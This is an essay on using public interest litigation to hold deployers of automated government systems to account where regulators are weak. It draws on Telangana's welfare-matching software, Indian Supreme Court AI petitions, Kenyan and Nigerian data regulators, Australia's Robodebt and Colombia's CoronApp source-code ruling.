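# Can courts supply AI oversight where regulators are weak?

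## What regulators do, and what courts could do in their place

In public interest litigation, someone sues on behalf of the public or a group without having to show that they were harmed themselves. Lawyers in India, Colombia, Kenya and other countries have used such suits for decades to make governments do what their agencies had neglected, often about pollution. More recently, they have challenged the automated systems that help decide who gets welfare, whom the police stop and what people see online. The defendant is usually the deployer, meaning the public body or company that uses an AI system on people, rather than the developer that built it. These suits matter most where the agency that should supervise deployers does not exist, has no staff or has no influence.

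### Ration cards in Telangana

Telangana, an Indian state of more than 30 million people, had no data protection agency to oversee it when it began using software to help decide who should get subsidised food. The fullest account is *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation that the Pulitzer Center supported and Al Jazeera published. The system, Samagra Vedika, started in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food security cards the same year, and by 2018 used it for most of its welfare schemes. A family cannot hold a card if, among other things, it owns a car or has a member in a regular job, and the software searches as many as 30 government databases for signs of either.

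Those databases have little in common except names, addresses and dates of birth, which clerks record inconsistently. Amnesty International's (2024) technical explainer describes how the system matches records despite this, using a technique called entity resolution. The software cleans the records, discards pairs that cannot match and groups the likely ones. It then scores each remaining pair for similarity, predicts whether both records belong to one person, and combines the matches into a single profile. Each match is a guess that depends on where the cut-off is set. A looser cut-off catches more fraud but also strikes off more honest families. David Nolan, an Amnesty researcher, told Al Jazeera that governments have a reason to prefer a loose cut-off, since they must find enough fraud to justify what the system costs. This is an argument about incentives, and outsiders do not know where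 Telangana set its threshold.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. Officials left her renewal application undecided for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because the software had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller then ill with cancer, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. The officials accepted the evidence but rejected her again, wrongly claiming that the family earned too much. They were allowed to overrule the software, but had to give reasons and evidence only when they did so.

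It is hard to say how many other families lost food this way. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but the software arrived only in 2016, and officials had other reasons to cancel cards. The best figure exists because S. Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, went to court. The Telangana High Court refused to hear his public interest petition, and he went to the Supreme Court. The judges there said the state should have been more cautious and told it to verify all the cancelled cards in the field, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* (19 lakh is 1.9 million).

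That was in April 2022. By July officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications for a recheck and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The state had earlier claimed that the software attributed a car or house to the wrong person in under five percent of cases, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. Families who asked for a recheck probably had better grounds than those who did not, which pushes the 7.5 percent up. The state was reviewing its own decisions, which may push it down. An approval also does not prove that the software, rather than a clerk, made the original mistake.

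The order did not settle matters. The High Court found two women eligible in November 2023, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, as The Reporters' Collective noted in *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. When the state invited applications, it screened them with the same software, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). In July 2026, ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, were still asking the government to carry out the Supreme Court's direction. By then, the chief minister had ordered a single welfare card with AI-based profiling and no "human interface", according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026).

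### Five functions, and who can perform them

A working regulator in Telangana would have had five jobs. It would have written a rule, for example that no card may lapse without notice. It would have collected information on how often the software made mistakes, and carried out inspections by visiting a sample of the families struck off. It would have punished the department for breaking the rule, and checked a year later whether anything had changed. Courts have powers that overlap with each of these jobs, though more with some than with others.

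| Function | What a regulator does | What a court can do with its ordinary powers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Sets duties for all deployers in advance | Interprets existing law for the case at hand; a few supreme courts go further and lay down rules of their own |
| Collecting information | Demands records from any deployer at any time | Orders the parties to produce documents that bear on the case |
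| Inspecting | Sends its own staff to test systems | Has no inspectors; must appoint outsiders or tell someone else to look |
| Punishing | Fines deployers or suspends their systems | Awards damages, halts unlawful practices and punishes disobedience of its own orders |
| Following up | Returns to check on compliance | Normally closes the file at judgment, unless it decides to keep the case open |

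A regulator can also require an impact assessment before a system goes into use. This is a study of the harm the system may do and how the deployer will limit it. A court usually becomes involved after the harm has occurred.

Courts are least able to replace regulators at inspection. In Telangana, the Supreme Court had to rely on the government it was correcting to do the checking. A judge can instead appoint an expert committee to investigate facts or propose measures that judges cannot assess alone, but someone has to pay its members and the defendant has to let them in.

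The more basic limit is that a court acts only when someone sues. A regulator can look for the worst deployer in the country, while a judge sees only the deployer that a litigant happened to notice. The judge can also turn the suit away, as India's Supreme Court did with an AI petition in August 2026. Indian judges sometimes open a case on their own initiative after reading a newspaper, but they then depend on a reporter having noticed the problem.

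### The regulators in 2026

A low-capacity state is one whose agencies lack the staff, money, expertise or independence to enforce the rules they have. The term suits an agency doing a particular task better than it suits a whole country. India, for example, counts as a low-capacity state, yet it promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people. The signs of low capacity are fairly easy to observe: posts stay empty, the budget falls far short of the agency's own plans, the agency carries out few inspections for the number of bodies it supervises, and it seems to overlook other government departments.

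India's Data Protection Board is an extreme case of a weak regulator. The government legally established it on 13 November 2025 (Clyde & Co, *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime*, 2025) and invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026. It had still not finalised the appointments on 14 November 2026, a ministry official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). On 13 November 2026, companies had gained the right to apply to the Board for registration as consent managers, the intermediaries through whom people give and withdraw consent (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). Courts had meanwhile been referring litigants to the Board, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026). Judges like to defer to specialised bodies and may do so even when those bodies have no members, which weakens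 the hope that courts will step in where regulators are absent.

Filling the five seats might not have helped Bismillah Bee. India's 2023 data protection statute does not take full effect until 13 May 2027. *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) explains that the statute lets the state process personal data for subsidies and benefits without consent, and lets the government exempt whole agencies. The Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to the exemptions.

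Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has staff and a substantial caseload. In the year to June 2025 it was allocated 860.3 million shillings, received 2,071 complaints and carried out 46 audits and inspections against a target of 50, according to its accounts in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. It blamed the shortfall on private organisations that could not afford its accredited auditors. Third-party audits, which are done by an outside professional rather than by the regulator or the firm being inspected, have the weakness that someone must pay for them. The office's awareness campaign reached only 22 of Kenya's 47 counties for lack of money. (The same document gives two figures for the year's penalty notices, seven and twenty.) The office's plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost 12.6 billion shillings,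 according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. That is about 2.5 billion a year, or about three times its allocation for the year to June 2025. Since the Data Protection Act of 2019 the office has received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Money seems to be less of a constraint in Nigeria, where the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's compliance revenue rose from 1.5 billion naira in 2024 to 4.99 billion in 2025. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its investigations fell from 213 to 146 over the same period, and it had 38,661 major data handlers on its register. Of the 2,224 audit returns that it breaks down by sector, financial firms filed 897 and the whole public sector filed 42. The commission describes its approach as restorative rather than punitive. It acknowledges that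 many organisations skip the human review that the statute requires for automated decisions, notoriously in credit scoring, and that the people affected hardly know such decisions exist.

*Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026) found limited confidence in Nigeria's institutions among 27 Nigerian lawyers who answered questions and seven more in a focus group. The 27 were volunteers from a WhatsApp group of about 400, so their answers are only weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

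None of the three countries appears to have a binding statute specifically on AI. Okoro and colleagues note that Nigeria's 2024 national AI strategy puts no legal duty on any institution. Kenya's data office lists AI among the emerging issues that "may lack legal framework". India has relied on voluntary guidelines alongside its data law. A lawyer challenging an AI system in any of these countries therefore has to base the case on data protection law, general administrative law and the constitution.

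### Public interest litigation

India's form of public interest litigation developed after the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed its opponents and censored the press. The Supreme Court had accepted the detentions, holding in *ADM Jabalpur v Shivkant Shukla* (1976) that detainees could not challenge them in court while the Emergency lasted. Afterwards several of its judges, led by P. N. Bhagwati and V. R. Krishna Iyer, began opening the court to people who had never been able to use it. A common reading is that they were also trying to win back the public's trust.

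The obstacle was standing, the legal right to bring a particular case before a court, which judges had traditionally reserved for the injured person. Prisoners and bonded labourers rarely have the money or freedom to sue. In *S. P. Gupta v Union of India* (1981) the court held that any member of the public acting in good faith could sue on behalf of people who could not go to court themselves because of poverty or disability, and that a letter could serve as the petition. It had already acted on a letter from Sunil Batra, an inmate of Delhi's Tihar jail, who reported that a warder had tortured another prisoner. Masood's petition about other people's ration cards relies on these rulings.

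Elsewhere, access to the courts widened mostly through new constitutions. Colombia's 1991 constitution created the tutela, a fast and informal action by which anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. The judge must rule within ten days. The tutela resembles public interest litigation but differs from it in that claimants normally defend their own rights. The same constitution adds a separate "popular action" for collective interests such as a clean environment. Argentina's 1994 reform allowed the ombudsman and registered associations to bring the amparo, a summary action to protect rights, on behalf of groups. Kenya's 2010 constitution lets any person sue in the public interest and requires courts to accept informal documents where necessary. In the Philippines, judges made much of the change themselves. In *Oposa v Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court let a group of children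 sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and those not yet born, and in 2010 it issued special rules of procedure for environmental cases.

These routes differ in whom one can sue, and their courts vary considerably in strength. Constitutional rights traditionally bind only the state. Applying them to private parties as well is called horizontal application, and Kenya's constitution provides for it by binding "all persons". Without it, a constitutional petition may be possible against a welfare department but not against a lender that uses the same kind of software in the same way.

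### The orders a judge can make

Mandamus is a court order that compels a public body, or sometimes a company, to perform a legal duty. It works best when the duty is definite. A judge can readily compel a department to answer an application it has ignored for four years. If the law leaves the answer to the department's discretion, the judge will usually tell it to decide again properly rather than decide for it.

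A court using a continuing mandamus keeps the case open, demands progress reports and issues further orders. India's Supreme Court adopted the term in *Vineet Narain v Union of India* (1997), a case about investigators who had been slow to pursue bribes to politicians. The judges reasoned that one final order would achieve little if the agency did not want to investigate.

An interim order is a temporary order a judge makes before deciding the case. Roughly, the judge asks whether the claimant has a serious argument and whether waiting would do more harm than acting now. Bee's ration was up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. An order to keep supplying it until someone had checked on the car would have cost the state less than six dollars a ration.

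All of these rely on contempt, the offence of disobeying a court order, which courts can punish with a fine or prison. Indian statute caps prison terms at six months and fines at 2,000 rupees, a trivial sum for a ministry, and judges rarely jail senior officials. So in practice, much of the pressure comes from making an official appear in person and explain the delay.

### Why pollution is the comparison

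Court orders against AI deployers are too few and too recent for anyone to have measured their effects well. Environmental orders have a record of several decades in countries including India, Argentina and the Philippines, and the two kinds of case are alike in the ways that matter to a judge. Dirty air harms many people, most of whom lose too little or are too poor to sue alone. The facts are technical. An agency has a duty to act but does not, and the defendant is a city, a ministry or a large company. Telangana's cancelled cards fit this description closely, and the state's information technology department defended the system as "transparent and accountable".

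The main difference is that outsiders can measure pollution. Anyone can have water from downstream of a tannery tested in a laboratory, and satellites can observe a factory without its permission. People also tend to notice a foul river, but someone turned down by a credit model may never learn that a model was used. Amnesty worked for about a year on an audit of Samagra Vedika but could not complete it because it failed to get access to the software. The state had already refused to give Al Jazeera's reporters the source code, saying that Posidex Technologies, which built the system, had rights over it.

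Results are somewhat easier to access than code. The 2022 field checks found thousands of wrongful refusals without anyone reading the program. But the checks depended on records of the cancelled cards, which the state held, and on officials who went out to verify them because the Supreme Court had ordered them to.

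## How an AI case gets into court, and why judges turn it away

To get an AI case heard, a claimant needs standing, a legal ground and judges willing to act. In India, the first two are now fairly easy to establish, at least when the deployer is a public body. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026 the Supreme Court turned away three petitions asking for general safeguards on AI, each time because the judges thought the government should handle the matter.

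### Standing

Indian judges generously apply the *S. P. Gupta* rule, which lets anyone acting in good faith sue on behalf of others. Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate, argued his own petition on government AI before the Supreme Court on 13 August 2026. He had no client and, as far as press reports show, did not say that any system had harmed him. The Supreme Court of India's *Daily Cause List* (2026) for 24 August includes another public interest petition under his name, and the court had listed a third for 14 August.

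Courts occasionally dismiss a petition because it fails the good faith requirement. In *Subhash Kumar v State of Bihar* (1991) the petitioner complained that a steel company was polluting the Bokaro river. The Supreme Court concluded that he was pursuing a personal grudge against the company, dismissed the petition and made him pay costs.

Australians have a harder time getting into court. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian litigators, advocates and scholars about suing over automated decisions. They list standing among the familiar obstacles, along with the risk that a losing claimant will have to pay the other side's costs.

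India's easy access to the courts has a drawback, though. A lawyer with a general concern about AI can reach the highest court before anyone who has lost a pension to a faulty match, and the judges then consider the issue without the facts of a specific case.

### Legal grounds

India's constitution contains no express, enforceable right to a clean environment. Judges derived one from Article 21, which forbids the state to take away anyone's life or personal liberty except by a procedure established by law. In *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the procedure must also be fair. In *Francis Coralie Mullin v Administrator, Union Territory of Delhi* (1981) it held that "life" means life with dignity, including adequate food, clothing and shelter. It later held in *Subhash Kumar*, a petition it dismissed as motivated by a personal grudge, that the right to life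 includes water and air free of pollution. Article 32 lets people take breaches of fundamental rights straight to the Supreme Court, so they could now take cases about polluted rivers there directly.

AI claimants need less legal invention, because the rights they would use already exist. India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as part of Article 21 in *K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* (2017). To justify an intrusion on privacy, the state must show that a law authorises it, that it serves a legitimate aim and that it is proportionate, meaning roughly that no milder measure would work and the benefit justifies the harm. The first requirement is the most useful for challenging AI, since governments often deploy systems before legislating, if they legislate at all.

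S. Q. Masood, the activist behind the Telangana ration card case, used this argument against facial recognition in Hyderabad. Police officers had photographed him in public in 2021, according to MediaNama (2023). He told South First, in *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance*, that he sent them a legal notice asking what law allowed it and got no reply. He petitioned the Telangana High Court, which asked the state and the police to respond in January 2022, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench. Digital rights activists hoped for a ruling with national reach, and Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* called the case a test case.

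The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* reports the police commissioner's answer. He said officers use the tool only on people who move about suspiciously, or whom they suspect of a crime or think likely to be involved in one. He said it compares their photographs with images of offenders and missing persons. The phrase "likely to be involved" gives officers a lot of discretion. The case was still pending in January 2023, and there seems to have been no judgment since.

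A claimant could also rely on Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law. Since *E. P. Royappa v State of Tamil Nadu* (1974), Indian courts have treated arbitrary state action as a breach of that guarantee, so a claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Software that mistakes a rickshaw puller for a car owner because their names are similar is arbitrary in the ordinary sense of the word. Australian discrimination law is less helpful. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor, told Fraser and Stardust that it assumes "bigoted humans", which makes it a poor fit for machines.

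Fair administrative action is probably the strongest ground in a welfare case. It requires officials to give people notice, a chance to answer and reasons before taking something away. Indian judges derive it from common law and from Article 21, while Article 47 of Kenya's constitution states it outright and adds a right to written reasons. The claimant only has to show that the rations stopped without explanation, and does not need to know how the software works.

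A right of access to information helps claimants who do not yet know enough to bring any other claim. India's Right to Information Act of 2005 lets citizens request government records, with an exception for trade secrets. Article 35 of Kenya's constitution also covers privately held information that someone needs to protect a right. Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on such a right in 2025 when it ordered the release of a government app's source code.

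AI claimants mainly lack a statute written for their problem. India's Parliament passed a water pollution law in 1974 and an air pollution law in 1981, so judges in pollution cases could say that they were only making officials enforce those laws. The gap matters in the United States too, where there is no general federal AI statute. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions involving AI and concluded that outcomes depended less on where AI had done harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. Corporations made up 77 percent of the defendants and government bodies only about 7 percent, so the finding is mainly about private deployers.

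### Suing a private deployer

Most fundamental rights in India bind only "the State", so someone rejected by a bank's credit model usually needs another way to challenge the decision. She can sue under consumer or data protection law, or ask a judge to order the banking regulator to do its job. High Courts can also issue orders to private bodies that perform public duties. In *Kaushal Kishor v State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), a majority of the Supreme Court held that people can enforce their rights to free speech and to life and liberty against private parties. That seems to cover privacy, but the judges did not make clear what a private defendant would have to do.

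Other constitutions are more direct:

- Kenya's bill of rights binds companies as well as the state. Kenyans have used their constitution against both a state identity scheme and Worldcoin, a private project that scanned people's eyes.
- South Africa's binds a company to the extent that the right in question suits a private relationship.
- Argentina's amparo is available against private parties as well as public authorities.
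- Colombia's tutela reaches private parties that provide a public service, and those over whom the claimant has no real means of defence. A user locked out of a dominant platform can argue that she is in that position.

Horizontal application lets a claimant sue a private company, but the tests courts use were designed for governments. A state must show a legitimate public aim for what it does, whereas a lender is entitled to pursue profit. A company also doesn't usually owe its customers a hearing. Judges have to decide how much of each duty applies to a company, and a lender's lawyers will argue that very little does.

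### Goswami v. Union of India

Goswami's petition concerned only the state, so he did not face this difficulty. He asked the Supreme Court to declare that the government breaches the constitution when it uses AI in administration and surveillance without a statute, human oversight and a right to an explanation. Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*, sets out the rest of what he wanted:

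- an inventory of the high-risk AI systems that the central government's ministries and agencies use or plan to use;
- impact assessments and independent bias audits of every existing system in welfare allocation, predictive policing, facial recognition and content moderation, all made public within six weeks;
- an expert committee, with members nominated by the court, to write guidelines within three months that would bind as law until Parliament legislated;
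- an interim order stopping the central and state governments from deploying new high-risk systems, or substantially expanding them, without safeguards such as a prior impact assessment, notice with reasons, human review and a named officer responsible for the final decision;
- a direction to the government to start work on a statute.

The idea of binding guidelines was plausible. Under India's constitution, the Supreme Court's rulings on the law bind all other courts, and it can issue any order needed for "complete justice". The court had used such powers in 1997 to issue the Vishaka guidelines on sexual harassment at work.

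The judges began the hearing by saying, "Tell us what can we do," according to the Free Press Journal. Goswami said he was pressing only for the inventory, which would list each system's legal basis, vendor, purpose, use of data, safeguards, complaints procedure and audit status. Chief Justice Surya Kant, sitting with Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana, told him to send the petition to the government as a representation, a formal request that officials consider something. The Chief Justice explained that the issue was "highly technical" and the judges were "not the experts", and that AI was "a policy domain".

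Goswami had already sent the government a representation in February. The judges closed the case "without expressing any opinions on the merits" and gave the government "liberty" to consider his suggestions, which officials were already free to do. The reported order sets no deadline and does not require a reply. The only benefit to later claimants is that they can raise his arguments again, because the judges did not rule against any of them.

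Both reasons apply better to the petition as a whole than to the part Goswami pressed. Judges would need expert help to write rules for bias audits, and would be making policy if they did, but they need no expertise to tell ministries to list the systems they use. Courts regularly order governments to describe their actions in an affidavit. M. C. Mehta, an environmental lawyer, asked for such an affidavit in his 1985 petition on Delhi's air, as Iyengar, Dolšak and Prakash (2019) recount in *Selectively Assertive*, and the case eventually changed the fuel used in the city's buses. But someone has to decide which systems count as high-risk, and India has no general AI statute that defines the term. A demand for information from every ministry, with no dispute about any particular system, also looks more like a parliamentary inquiry than a lawsuit.

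The remark about expertise is hard to reconcile with the Chief Justice's statement that the judiciary had already regulated its own use of AI comprehensively. *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that the court published draft regulations in June. The copy on the Calcutta High Court's website covers transparency, auditability, proportionality and prohibited uses, which is close to what Goswami wanted for ministries. The judges evidently found enough expertise to regulate AI in the courts. This weakens the point about expertise but not the point about policy, because judges run the courts and do not run the ministries.

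The same three judges of the Supreme Court of India agreed that day to hear another AI petition. A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, was challenging the Delhi Police's alleged use of facial recognition on students protesting at Jantar Mantar, the capital's usual protest site. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), he argues that no law authorises the practice, that it fails the *Puttaswamy* tests and that the police have admitted doing no privacy impact assessment. Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the bench sent notice to the central government and the police commissioner.

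Facial recognition is at least as technical as the contents of an inventory. Rahim is also asking for a lot, since he wants the court to restrain the surveillance until Parliament passes a law. Earlier petitions on the subject were already pending, which helped him because the judges could attach his to them.

### Restraint or expected resistance

Judges who turn away AI cases say they are exercising restraint. Ministers and legislators answer to voters, can weigh competing needs and can amend a rule that works badly, while a court hears only the parties in front of it and has no budget to spend.

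Judicial restraint is a good explanation for the refusal of December 2025. Aarati Sah, an advocate, had asked the Supreme Court to make the government license AI systems, especially those that can produce deepfakes, and to hold platforms such as Meta and Google to account. Lawyers for both companies told the judges that the government had published draft rules on AI-generated content in October and invited comments, according to the legal reporter Raghuvanshi. *Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content* (Bawa, 2025) reports that the court closed the case on 4 December. The government issued its rules in February 2026, but they require labels on AI-generated content rather than the licences Sah wanted.

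This explanation fits *Goswami* less well. The judges do not appear to have pointed to any draft covering AI in welfare or policing, and deference is harder to justify when the other institution is not acting. On 30 November 2026 Justices Bagchi and Mohana turned away a third petition, in which the advocate Puneet Bhasin asked for protection against manipulation by social media algorithms and AI. Roy reports in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation* that they called the issue one of "seminal importance" but said it needed legislation. They added that *Puttaswamy* already provided the legal basis for the right Bhasin wanted. Future claimants can quote that remark, but it carries little weight because it came in an order refusing to hear a case.

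Iyengar and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. Based on four environmental disputes, they suggest that India's Supreme Court acts when it does not expect organised groups to resist. Judges depend on governments to carry out their orders, and they lose authority each time a government openly ignores one. The researchers build on political scientist Diana Kapiszewski's theory of "tactical balancing", in which judges weigh the law against public opinion, political consequences and their court's standing.

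The court was firm in two of the disputes. It told about 400 tanneries in Kanpur that were discharging waste into the Ganges to install treatment plants or close. Most of the tanners were Muslims, migrant workers and members of lower castes, who had little political influence, while cleaning the river was a popular cause. In 1998, the court ordered commercial vehicles in Delhi to switch to compressed natural gas. When the city government announced in 2001 that it would not comply, the judges rebuked it and it gave way.

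In the other two, the judges threatened but did not punish. They have been ordering governments to map and protect wetlands since at least 2001, and once complained that officials had made a joke of the proceedings, but little changed in practice. They also did not force the states around Delhi, where farmers are a powerful lobby, to stop the burning of crop stubble that fouls the capital's air every winter.

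This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, and the researchers say they did not test a causal claim. They chose the four disputes for their contrast, but the disputes differed in more than expected resistance. The Kanpur and Delhi orders each needed one local government and a known technical fix, while wetlands and crop fires involved many authorities and had no simple remedy, so judges might have held back because the problem was hard. Delhi's transport companies were also organised and did resist, so the theory depends on judging afterwards whose resistance counted. In November 2019, weeks before the article appeared, the court summoned the top civil servants of three states over the crop fires and told those states to pay small farmers who did not burn.

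The study is also about whether judges enforce rulings they have already made, whereas *Goswami* ended before there was any ruling. The theory fits these admission outcomes fairly well. Goswami's full petition would have burdened every ministry and state government, and no organised group backed him. Meta and Google had senior counsel present when the court closed Sah's case. But judicial restraint would lead to the same refusals, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

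Rahim's case could be more informative. The police are a powerful opponent, but *Puttaswamy* gives the judges a test to apply, so judicial restraint is no reason to avoid a decision. Agreeing to hear him carried almost no risk for the court. If his petition then sits undecided for years, as Masood's seems to have done in Hyderabad, the more likely explanation is that the judges expect resistance. Delay alone would not prove this, because Indian courts are slow even with uncontroversial cases.

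### Narrow cases and broad ones

The scope of the petition predicts the result at least as well as either theory.

| Petition | What it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masood on ration cards | One state's cancelled food cards | High Court refused; Supreme Court ordered field checks in 2022 |
| Masood on facial recognition | Police in one city | High Court asked for a response in 2022; no known judgment |
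| Sah | AI-generated content in general | Supreme Court closed it in 2025 because draft rules existed |
| Goswami | All high-risk government AI | Supreme Court sent it to the government in 2026 |
| Rahim | Police surveillance of one protest | Supreme Court agreed to hear it in 2026 |
| Bhasin | Manipulation by platforms and AI in general | Supreme Court sent it to the government in 2026 |

Six petitions that reached the press are not a representative sample, and the narrow ones had other advantages, such as a photograph or a list of cancelled cards to show the judges. Still, the pattern matches what experienced litigators say. Fraser and Stardust found that Australian law handles concrete harm to individuals far better than harm spread across a system. Their interviewees look for a client whose facts fit an existing legal claim, which the barrister Min Guo called "retrofitting". One litigator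 had used property law to stop the government taking phones from people in immigration detention, because no human rights claim was available.

Australia's best-known case of this kind is the class action over Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from people on welfare. Tribunal decisions, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had failed to stop it. In the settlement, the government agreed to repay more than 751 million Australian dollars and withdraw debt notices worth over a billion.

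Fraser and Stardust recruited participants largely through their own networks and did not count wins and losses, so their study shows how litigators think rather than what works. Australia also has no federal bill of rights, so its lawyers have to rely on indirect legal arguments that an Indian claimant can skip. But having a victim and a specific decision to challenge should still help in other countries, because judges can then decide the case without writing policy.

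Global counts of AI disputes don't show whether narrow cases win more often. *Beyond regulation* describes 500 disputes from 39 countries and jurisdictions, which Assunção collected while studying law at the University of São Paulo. She sorted them by topic rather than by who won, and included some rulings by data protection authorities, which are not courts. Only 49 of the disputes concern the administrative use of AI, while 92 concern the legal profession, including lawyers who filed invented precedents. One of her examples shows that a narrow claim can get a full judgment and still fail. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged a visa refusal that officials had made with the help of a sorting tool called Chinook. The court upheld the refusal because a human officer had made the final decision.

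Narrow cases can hurt other people in the same position, because a deployer can settle with the one person who sued and keep the system running. Terry Carney, a long-serving member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, told Fraser and Stardust that cynical settlements of this kind helped to delay an effective challenge to Robodebt. The class action over Robodebt also ended in a settlement that created no binding law. A clear defeat can sometimes do more good than a settlement. Lizzie O'Shea, a solicitor, described how a Melbourne clinic sued the city council for failing to stop people harassing its patients, and lost. Politicians could then no longer say that the council was responsible, and they created protected zones around clinics. Goswami did not get even a clear defeat, because the judges never decided whether the law covers his complaint.

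A claimant can try to combine the two approaches. Michael Rivette, a senior barrister, told Fraser and Stardust that he adds an untested claim of wider importance to a conventional one, provided it does not hurt his client. In Telangana, a widow could ask for her ration card back and also for the error rate of the software that cancelled it. The judges could then order disclosure of the error rate because they needed it to decide her case. Rahim has already taken this approach. His petition is about one protest, but he also asks the authorities to disclose the technologies, databases and vendor arrangements behind the surveillance.

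## Orders to disclose how a system works

In February 2025 Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the health ministry to hand over the source code of CoronApp, a mobile app the government had used to track Covid-19. Source code is a program's instructions as developers write them. The app recorded users' locations, used Bluetooth and wifi to detect contact with infected people, and let users report their symptoms. By December 2020 people had downloaded it about 13.5 million times.

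On 6 August 2020, according to Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the National Digital Agency for the code of the app it had developed and a record of every change. The agency refused in October, saying that the code could expose users' personal information and that the app was unfinished. It refused again in November, adding that the National Health Institute owned the copyright. Upegui filed a tutela in December, and two courts had rejected it by the end of February. The first judge reasoned that caution favoured secrecy because the matter was technical and specialised.

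The Constitutional Court picked the case for review in June 2021 but did not decide it until 26 February 2025, four and a half years after Upegui's request. By then the ministry had turned CoronApp into another app, Minsalud Digital, and then withdrawn it.

### Who has to prove harm

Colombia's transparency statute, Law 1712 of 2014, presumes that the public may see whatever a public body holds. A body that wants to keep something secret has to pass a four-part "harm test" by showing that:

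1. secrecy serves an aim that the constitution or a statute recognises;
2. one of the exceptions listed in the statute covers the information;
3. disclosure would cause harm that is present, probable and specific;
4. the harm would outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

A decree defines "present", "probable" and "specific" as used in the third part. Harm is present if it is neither remote nor hypothetical. It is probable if the circumstances that could cause it exist, and specific if the body can identify it individually rather than point to a general effect.

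The agency passed the first part of the test, since Colombia's constitution protects privacy, public health and intellectual property. It failed the second because it never said which exception it was relying on. The Corte Constitucional held that this omission alone violated Upegui's rights, but it still compared the agency's reasons with the exceptions. The exceptions cover trade secrets but not copyright. They cover public health only where a law expressly forbids disclosure, and no law did so for this code, so privacy was the only reason left to consider.

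The privacy argument failed on the technical facts. A properly built app keeps users' data in protected databases, separate from the code, so the ministry could release the code without the data. The appeal court's own technical expert had pointed out that a fraudster could build a fake copy of the app without the code. Even the agency, answering the judges' questions in 2022, said that developers could protect personal data while the code was public. The harm it warned of from unnamed attackers was neither probable nor specific. The agency had promised to publish only a "definitive" version, which software never reaches, and it had not weighed the harm against the public interest.

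The judges accepted that publishing code can carry risks but decided that the agency had not proved any. They also criticised the lower courts for treating technical doubt as a reason for secrecy, when the statute requires judges to resolve doubt in favour of disclosure. India's Supreme Court took almost the opposite approach in *Goswami*, where it called AI too technical and left even an inventory of systems to the government.

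Putting the burden of proof on the agency helps judges who are not experts, because they only have to decide whether the agency has made its case. They still need some expertise, and the Colombian judges relied heavily on technical opinions from universities and digital rights groups. The agency might have won if it had been better prepared, with a security test showing a real flaw.

### What changed in Colombia

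The ministry had 15 working days to give Upegui the code and its full version history. It also had to tell him whether any current app used an updated version and, if so, give him that version. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did, but the order required delivery to Upegui rather than publication, so the ministry could have complied without anyone else knowing.

The ruling's wider effect comes from its account of algorithmic transparency, which the Corte Constitucional defined as the availability of information that lets people know how algorithmic systems work and assess their performance. The court treated this transparency as an essential part of the right of access to public information. Officials can provide it by publishing code, explaining a system's logic in plain language, or opening the system to outside audits, because people need only enough information to understand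 and judge the system.

The judges gave the digital agency and two watchdogs, the inspector general's office (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo), six months to write guidelines for the whole state. The watchdogs issued them on 30 September 2025 as *Directiva Conjunta No. 007*. Public bodies, and private ones that perform public functions, must publish each system's name, purpose, developer and types of data, along with a contact for objections. They must publish more about systems that allocate benefits, predict fraud or profile people, including the factors the system considers, the origin of any training data and a summary of an impact assessment made before launch. Each body must also complete an annual survey, and the watchdogs are to publish the results each March.

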